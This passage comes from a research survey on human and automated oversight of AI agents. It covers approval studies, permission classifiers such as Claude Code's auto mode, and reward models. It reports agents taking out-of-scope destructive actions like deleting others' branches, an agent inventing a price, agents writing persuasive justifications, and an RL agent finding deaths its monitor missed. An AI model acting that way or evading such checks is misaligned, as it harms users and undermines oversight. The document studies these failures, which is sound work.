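| Magentic-UI, simulated user with notes on the task | 30.3% | 51.9% |

The simulated user with notes improved the score by 21.6 percentage points, although the agent asked it for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so in principle most of the improvement could have come from its answers rather than its guidance. It also accidentally gave away the correct answer in 6% of the tasks in which the agent produced one. Mozannar and colleagues regard the scores as a lower bound on the value of human feedback because a real user can step in at any moment, but a real user can also be distracted or wrong.

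*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested more open-ended tasks with real users. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the related-work section of a paper. They could send messages at any time and edit the shared document. Users preferred the joint result to what an autonomous agent produced from the same opening request 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. They were judging work they had helped to make, which may have biased them in its favour. But a travel plan is good only if it suits the traveller, so hardly anyone is better placed to judge it.

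Involving a person also gives the agent new ways to fail. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of sessions with real users, such as agents not reporting what they were doing or when they had finished. When a language model played the user, teams often used up their 30 steps before delivering anything. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of travel plans delivered fell from 87% for the autonomous agent to 74% for the best collaborative version, while the average quality of delivered plans rose from 0.59 to 0.67 out of 1. If undelivered plans count as zero, the autonomous agent scores slightly higher with GPT-4o (0.52 against 0.49), but the collaborative version scores higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.64 against 0.57).

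All these agents ran on models from 2024, which often made mistakes that a person could easily spot. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are likely to be harder to spot.

### Preventing problems and catching them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of involving people, whereas the experiments above compare some involvement with none. The four strategies differed in how user and agent divided the work and how closely the user engaged with it. In the study, 48 participants oversaw agents on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but users with a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Overall, the strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problems users faced than on whether they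 corrected them.

One explanation is that users can remove a bad action from a plan before the agent takes it, whereas a person watching an agent must notice the action, recognise it as a problem and react in time. Chen and colleagues found that users' interventions depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement. Another possibility is that writing a plan improves an agent's behaviour, whether or not anyone approves it. A fair test of approval would need a further group, in which the agent writes the same plan and proceeds without asking.

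Watching an agent is also hard for practical reasons. Many agents show their reasoning in one panel and the browser in another, and eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Still, in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for a manipulative design when they were supervising an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which was safe but left the task unfinished.

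An approved plan may no longer match what users want, because they change their minds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed this in the same twelve-person trial of Magentic-UI. People approved a plan for ordering food and then wanted other dishes once they had seen the menu. Some asked for a different format after the agent had delivered the one they requested. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the three participants who noticed that day ticket prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest, and one the weekend price.

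Users may be unable to settle a choice when they approve a plan because they don't yet know a relevant fact, such as that prices vary. An agent can therefore follow an approved plan exactly and no longer do what its user wants. It can ask again when such choices arise, but the requests soon become tiresome. In a study of Magentic-UI, three participants found it excessive to be asked to approve a revised plan after they had requested the change themselves.

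### How well people check

Approval protects users only if they notice problems, and in the Magentic-UI trial they often did not. Among completed attempts, the user and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and made one up, and only three of the six users noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said that this rather defeated the point, but added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

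Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to make errors easier to find. Users had found Magentic-UI's record of every step, in text and screenshots, long and repetitive. In a second study, twelve people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a written summary with links to evidence, and 65% from a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the summaries came with different questions, but it fits people's explanations of their mistakes. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows mainly the process.

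The third study put the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and linked each item to the agent's record. Another twelve people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, a difference too small to suggest that the new display improved accuracy.

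The detailed figures are more discouraging than that total, since they work out to 13 of 24 wrong answers caught with each display. The new display's two additional correct judgements were about good answers that people using the old display had wrongly rejected. When people missed an error, their confidence on a scale of 1 to 7 averaged 3.6 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. With so few participants, these results are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the difference in confidence runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement raised people's confidence. The researchers had written the annotations to match the agent's own account, so the display showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement.

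People are also overconfident when they review code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people each a coding agent and six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

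The time participants spent was a better guide to whether they had resolved a hidden defect than how sure they felt. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved one and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. One good result from the agent may also be enough to undo the caution that follows a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

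### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people review requests less carefully as the requests accumulate. In the experiment that measured this most directly, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who passed 50 may have been less careful from the start.

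Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that it let through. Having a tester also review the commands the classifier let through would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

The 13.6% may not hold for all users, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no work of their own to lose. A programmer who sees a command that would wipe a year of work has a stronger reason to read it, but may also be in more of a hurry and may have approved the same kind of command hundreds of times.

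Evidence from real work points in the same direction but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so if people who do riskier work prefer manual approval, it would look worse than it is.

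Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refuses only dangerous commands will still approve 99.9% of them. Distinguishing careful users from those who approve out of habit requires knowing how they respond to bad requests, which the experiment measured.

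Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. But they often reject a plan in order to improve it. Similarly, most Magentic-UI users edited its plans, usually to add their own preferences. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment appeared only in permission prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch more of them in a plan.

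Many users let agents act without asking for approval each time. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, since a Python program can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Some of these users may be working in a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no harm, but the rest have given one approval, perhaps months ago, that covers every command since.

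### When asking pays

Whether a request is worth making depends on the risk, the cost of the harm, the time a review takes and the chance that the reviewer catches the problem. Let p be the chance that an action does harm, L the time that the harm would cost, c the catch rate and r the time for one review. On average, asking gains

pLc − r

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm that would take 10 hours to repair, and reviewing it takes 10 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so without review the average loss per action is 0.001 × 36,000 = 36 seconds. A reviewer prevents a fraction c of that loss.

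| Catch rate | Average loss prevented | After the 10-second review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts) | 1.8 seconds | −8.2 seconds |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 4.9 seconds | −5.1 seconds |
| 80% (a careful reviewer) | 28.8 seconds | +18.8 seconds |

Asking takes as much time as it saves at a catch rate of 10/36, or about 28%. The people in Yan's experiment, whose only job was to supervise, blocked about 60% of overreaching actions at roughly eight seconds a decision, so by this measure their reviews were well worth the time. Those in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Dissanayake and colleagues also had catch rates above 28%, but they spent minutes on each case, and a four-minute review can't save time overall when the average loss is 36 seconds.

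The calculation leaves out some losses on both sides. An interruption takes more than the seconds spent on the prompt, and a user who wrongly refuses a good action loses its benefit. A bad action can also harm people who never saw the request, such as a colleague whose branch is deleted, and some harm cannot be repaired at all.

Asking users to review only the riskier actions prevents much more harm for the time they spend. Suppose one of 1,000 actions will do the 10 hours of harm. Reviewing all of them takes 10,000 seconds and, at a catch rate of 13.6%, prevents an average loss of about 4,900 seconds. If a filter picks out 50 actions that include the harmful one, the review takes 500 seconds and prevents the same average loss. If the filter includes the harmful action only half the time, the review still prevents an average loss of about 2,450 seconds. Users may also read 50 prompts more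 carefully than 1,000.

This is the argument for requiring approval only for irreversible actions, which makes it important to choose the right moments to ask. One approach is to learn from when people step in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using CowPilot for 20 web tasks each, half of which the participants chose themselves. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions. People stepped in to correct errors, to express a preference they had not stated, or to handle something the agent could not, such as an awkward drop-down menu. Often they did not realise they had a preference until the agent was about to violate it. For example, someone who asks for toothpaste may think of the brand only when the wrong one appears.

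The researchers trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. They report accuracy improvements of 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points over the same models without training, but the untrained models were very inaccurate. The best trained model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as a program that never asks, because users intervened at only about one step in seven. Unlike that program, the model did predict some interventions. It scored 0.30 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the real interventions and raises fewer false alarms. A program that asks at every step scored 0.26. Predicting when users will intervene remains mostly unsolved, at least with a dataset of this size.

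Even so, users liked the web agent that Guo and colleagues built with the predictor. The agent asks only when it predicts an intervention, and 16 people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated CowPilot. Four of the 16 had used both systems, and the other 12 were new. The questions covered effort, control and speed, so the ratings don't measure whether the agent made fewer unnoticed mistakes.

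A predictor trained on interventions learns when people do step in, which the studies of checking suggest is often not when they should. If users overlook a made-up ticket price, the record contains no intervention at that step, and the model learns that there was no need to ask. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Here, Let Me Help*, watched 30 people work with web agents and found that users also sometimes steered the agent or prepared the page for it without stopping it, which leaves no pause to learn from.

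CowCorpus also includes a group of users who hardly ever intervened. Guo and colleagues left them out of the training data because there were no interventions to predict. Some of these users may have been content with everything the agent did, and others may not have been watching.

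## Automated approvers that stand in for the user

People rarely refuse dangerous commands that appear among routine prompts, so developers have built programs to approve actions for the user. The earliest copied one person's vetoes. Current coding agents instead give written rules to a language model, which has to infer from the conversation what the user agreed to.

### Learning a person's vetoes

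Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted a reinforcement-learning agent to learn a task without ever taking an action that its overseer considered unacceptable. Trial and error alone can't achieve this, because the agent has to try a disastrous action to learn that it is disastrous. So a person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its reward.

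After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to predict the person's vetoes. They set its threshold low to avoid missing a catastrophe, even though it would then block many harmless actions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, so the overseer needed no skill at the games.

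| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at a certain moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. Training therefore rewarded any death that the Blocker failed to recognise. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a way of dying that looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the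 Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

The veto also had to stay in place after the agent had learned. Agents in a comparison group, which received the penalties without having their actions blocked, never stopped causing catastrophes. Even an agent that had mastered Pong attempted about one catastrophe per hundred games, because its network kept forgetting the penalties as training continued.

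Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of example catastrophes the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. An approver therefore takes more human time to train when the agent already behaves well. Developers of coding agents face the same shortage of examples, since their agents seldom attempt anything dangerous.

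Roboticists are still working on automated approvers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned supervisor that decides when to take over from a robot's policy, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person as backup.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, relies on a language model's ability to apply a rule written in English without first seeing many examples of violations. By mid-November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

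Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which the program decides:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow a type of command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest permissions, such as one for any Python program.
2. Actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead by rule. Programmers can usually review and undo such edits through version control.
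3. A classifier, which is a separate language model, judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. Its quick first answer follows an instruction to block when in doubt, and a slower second look can overturn a block.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the refusal goes back to the agent, which looks for another way. Repeated refusals bring back the ordinary prompts.

A wrong refusal therefore usually leads to one retry rather than stopping the job. The original design gave a reason with the refusal, but most sessions now return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", so the agent has to guess what was wrong, as it does after a bare "no" from a user.

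Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches. Listing the shared branches changes nothing, so a rule allows it without the classifier. Saving the matching names to a project file also skips the classifier, which first checks the command to delete those branches from the server. A default rule blocks the deletion of lasting resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name, so the classifier should block the command. The agent might then delete only the local branches or ask the user what to do.

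When an agent gives part of a job to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised to the second. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It also checks each action the second agent takes and reviews the full record at the end.

### Why the agent's reasons stay out

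The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent can produce persuasive justifications for actions that help it finish a task, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. The classifier would then be judging the agent's description of the action, which is wrong in the cases the classifier most needs to catch, such as when an agent mistakes a colleague's branch for its own and describes it that way.

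The approver doesn't see tool outputs because they include web pages and files, where an attacker can plant instructions (prompt injection). Anthropic tested alternatives on its collection of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A classifier that read the agent's messages and the tool outputs did worse. One that read only the tool calls missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

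Leaving out tool outputs makes it harder for the classifier to catch out-of-scope actions. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Yang and colleagues measured the effect by running a common checking procedure on nine models. Even when the request specified whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs, compared with 4% with them.

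With the original, vaguer requests, the outputs did not help overall. Across all tasks, 58% of out-of-scope actions were approved without the outputs and 62% with them. This fits Anthropic's finding. Learning that a job belongs to someone else helps only if the approver also knows that other people's jobs are off limits.

### When a nearby instruction passes for consent

Anthropic's tests from March 2026, on 10,000 real tool calls and 52 real cases of overstepping, give the classifier's error rates at each stage.

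| Stage | Real calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the slower second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look reduces wrong refusals from about 850 to 40, but it also allows some actions that the first answer would have stopped. Saunders and colleagues instead accepted many needless blocks to avoid missing anything. A needless block does little harm in Pong, but one at every twelfth step would make a coding agent exasperating to use. The 17% corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

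In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would delete something or overwrite shared history. But it then accepted something in the conversation that looked like consent without checking whether the consent covered that action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history.

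"Clean up old branches" clearly authorizes deleting a finished branch on the user's own machine. The command to delete branches from the server also cleans up old branches, so the classifier may mistakenly approve it. An earlier approval can cause the same error. If the user agreed an hour ago to remove one named branch from the server, that agreement doesn't extend to a pattern that matches thirty. Even if the user wants most of the thirty gone, a single unfinished branch belonging to a colleague puts the whole command out of scope.

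A stricter classifier that required explicit permission for every detail would also block the local deletions, since the user never named those branches either. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose gains outweighed its losses. It describes auto mode as a large improvement over running with no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

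### Tests with vague requests

Outside researchers have focused on this weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the targets or the risk vague. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. In branch cleanup, it let through 17 of 22.

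Part of that figure comes from the design, because more than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits to files in the project folder, which are allowed without reaching the classifier. Some of those files recorded the state of running systems, so editing them did more than change code. Among the 160 actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. It caught sweeping operations more often than deletions of a single wrong target, which suggests that it responded more to an operation's size than to whether the user had authorised it.

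These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because that figure describes overeager actions from ordinary work at one company, while the benchmark's requests were deliberately vague. But users do write vague requests, and agents don't reliably stop to ask about them. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues found that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs with vague instructions crossed at least one boundary.

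Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 |

None of the three checkers blocked bad actions at a significantly different rate from good ones, so on these tasks a refusal was little evidence that an action was bad. The table is a poor way to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's proposals, and Claude Code's agent proposed far fewer out-of-scope actions. The checkers were also inconsistent. When the researchers submitted the same 24 Claude Code actions three times, the classifier approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

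Using a more capable model as the approver did not solve the problem. A stronger OpenAI model approved 82 of Codex's 84 bad actions, compared with 77 for the usual model in the same test. For Claude Code, a stronger model seemed to cut the number of missed bad actions from ten to one. But it declined to answer whenever the slower second check was needed, and the program treats a missing answer as a refusal. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly refused rose from 23 to 134.

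Telling the approver what the agent was allowed to do worked much better. The researchers added one sentence to each request, stating for example that the agent could delete only artifacts in the development area that belonged to the user and to a particular component. On the same recorded actions, the share of bad actions approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Wrong refusals also fell, to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

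The researchers derived those sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. A user would have to think of the limits unaided, and people often notice a preference only when an agent is about to violate it. Even so, the three words "local branches only" would settle most of the branch example. Auto mode treats such a statement as a reason to block actions that violate it, until the user withdraws it. But the classifier gets the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so it loses the limit if the program drops that message when shortening a long session. Anthropic recommends a written rule for limits that must hold.

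A user's stated limit can also fail because the approver weighs it against risk. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. It approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually remarking that the effect was small or reversible. This is reasonable as a judgement about harm, but the user had said not to take these actions.

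### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use in May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, against 6.3% under manual approval. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the sessions from 0 to 10, scoring separately the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored 7 or higher, and gives deleting rows from a live company database as an example of that level.

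These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the overall rate of harm also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. With invented totals, auto mode could have the better percentage and still do more harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
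| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

There is no evidence that the real totals look like this, but they could differ for ordinary reasons. For example, if the safety systems also react to attempts that the classifier blocks, auto mode's flagged sessions will include many in which nothing bad happened. Neither column includes harm in unflagged sessions.

Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have faced different risks. Assigning the mode at random would remove that difference, and grading a random sample of all sessions would give overall rates. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer than manual approval, but it can't establish how much safer. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports the claim that auto mode is safer more directly.

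Anthropic has also hired outsiders to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the approver, because only 0.09% of the attempts on average succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

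### Other ways to inform an approver

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex sends fewer actions to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. A second agent reviews only requests to go outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. The agent then found a safer way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

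The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The approval rate measures agreement with users, who approve nearly everything, so it is weak evidence that the approvals were right. The refusal rate is far better than the result Yang and colleagues obtained for Codex, but the synthetic cases involved leaking data, weakening security or irreversible operations. Those are easier to recognise from the action itself than a breach of an unstated limit on whose files the agent can delete. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless.

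Cursor, another coding tool, lets its classifier investigate before it decides. For example, the classifier can read a script that the agent wants to run. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe testing it on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of the company's own work, and on invented dangerous cases. They also ran cases repeatedly and took mixed decisions as a sign that the policy was unclear. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. They give no figure for the dangerous actions it lets through. If the agent still thinks a blocked action makes sense, Cursor asks the user.

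Wu and colleagues go further and let the approver see what a command does. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access and gives the approver a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the approver allows the command. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

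Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 6.7% on 682 tasks in which a careless agent could do harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. The six systems included Anthropic's auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its score doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

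Running `cleanup.sh` in an isolated copy first would show the approver which local branches it deletes before the loss becomes permanent. This helps less with the shared server, because the isolated copy can't reach it and the report would show an attempted connection but no deleted branches. Even with a complete list of the branches to be deleted, the approver would still have to work out which ones the user had agreed to lose.

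## Ranking candidate actions and search branches

An approver that ranks several candidate commands can pick a better one directly, while a checker that only blocks a bad command leaves the agent to come up with an alternative. A search may need hundreds of scores for a single task, so the approver is usually a model rather than a person, and the agent pursues whatever that model has learned to score highly.

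### Turning pairwise choices into scores

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and answer questions with references. They showed people two of its answers to the same question and asked which was better overall. They collected roughly 21,500 comparisons, using about 16,000 to train an approval model and the rest to test it.

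The approval model reads a question and one answer, and outputs a score r. Training assumes that the scores of two answers, A and B, determine how likely a person is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. For each comparison, training adjusts the model to reduce

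loss = −log P(the person's choice)

Suppose the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose answer A over answer B. If the person chooses A, training raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person chooses B, training raises B's score relative to A's in proportion to 0.73, so surprising choices change the model most. WebGPT counted a tie as half a vote for each answer. After training, the model can score a new answer without comparing it with another, so ranking 64 answers takes 64 scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 2,016 judgements.

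The size of a lead reflects how consistently people prefer one option, not how much they care. If 95% of programmers prefer the plan that spares a colleague's branch, that plan leads by about three points, whether the branch holds a month of work or a corrected typo. Pairwise choices alone therefore don't provide the ratings needed in Christiano's bridge example.

### What the scorer learned from

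Many papers describe agents as guided by feedback or by a reward model when no person has approved anything. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses the standard terms "outcome reward model" for a model that scores a finished attempt and "process reward model" for one that scores each step. Neither term specifies whether the scores come from human approval.

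An approval model like WebGPT's learns from people's judgements, while an outcome evaluator learns from whether attempts succeeded. Outcome evaluators can also score single steps. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), a common way to label a step automatically is to let the model continue from it many times and score it by the fraction of continuations that succeed. If 12 of 16 continuations pass the final test, the step gets 0.75. A third option is to prompt a general language model to judge the candidates, without training it to do so.

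These scorers can disagree about the same action. Suppose an action passes the test for the branch request if no branch older than ninety days remains anywhere. Deleting by pattern on the shared server always passes, so an outcome evaluator learns to rate it highly. An approval model trained on programmers' choices would probably rank it last. A prompted model might detect the danger, but like the permission checkers, it would have to guess at limits the user never stated.

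### Choosing among finished answers

In best-of-n selection, the agent produces n complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Nakano and colleagues used the approval model to score 64 answers per question from their largest model. People preferred the top-scoring answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. 56% of the time, they preferred it to answers written by the people who had shown the model how to use the browser.

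On the Bradley-Terry scale, 68% is a lead of about 0.75 points. Doubling the number of human demonstrations added only about 0.13 points, so selection added as much as nearly six doublings would have if that trend had continued. Part of the advantage is hindsight, because 64 attempts visit many more websites than one and the approval model evaluates what each of them found. But each question took 64 browsing sessions instead of one. The researchers found that, for a given amount of computation, a limited amount of selection was usually worthwhile. Their efficient settings were 4 answers for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for one with 175 billion.

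A score for a whole answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people grade mathematical solutions one step at a time. The graders marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the marks only up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset has about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. A model trained on it predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a solution is the product:

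score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of them falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.27. This suits mathematics, where one false step can invalidate everything after it.

When choosing solutions for people to grade, the researchers preferred those with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current model, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation with a large model as the grader, a similar strategy needed about 2.6 times fewer labels than choosing solutions at random.

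The step-graded model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of difficult school mathematics, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 recent exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. These figures compare selection methods and don't measure the gain over a single unselected solution. The two trained models had also learned from different data, but step labels again produced better results when Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large model to grade them.

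The graders were approving steps on a question that has a correct answer, so any competent mathematician would mark most of the steps the same way. But two programmers may reasonably disagree about which old branches to keep, and a model trained on one programmer's approvals may then misjudge what the other wants.

### Choosing one action at a time

Best-of-n is a poor fit for agents whose attempts have lasting effects. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable flight. A scorer could identify the best booking, but the user would have paid for all eight. The alternative is to score several proposed actions at each step and run only the best one.

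Web-Shepherd is a scorer for web agents that works this way. It first turns the user's request into a checklist of a few subgoals, such as finding a product and filtering the results. For each proposed action, it writes a short assessment and predicts whether each subgoal is complete ("Yes"), under way ("In Progress") or neither ("No"). The score is the average over the checklist of

P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress")

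To build its training data, the researchers had human experts carry out tasks on real websites and treated each expert's action as the preferred one, so approval is inferred from what the experts did. They sampled other actions from language models, used rules to remove some that would have worked equally well, and labelled the rest as rejected. GPT-4o wrote the checklists used in training. A version trained on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss performed worse, especially on unfamiliar websites, apparently because it made little use of the checklist.

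Choosing better at each step matters because errors accumulate. If a task needs ten right actions in a row and no mistake can be repaired, an agent whose first choice is right 90% of the time completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The agent could instead propose four candidates at each step and have a selector choose among them.

| How often the selector picks a right action | Tasks completed |
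|---|---|
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% |

At 97%, the completion rate more than doubles. At 90%, the gain disappears and picking at random would do just as well, even though the agent has made 40 proposals instead of 10 and obtained a score for each. Below 90%, the agent would do better without the selector.

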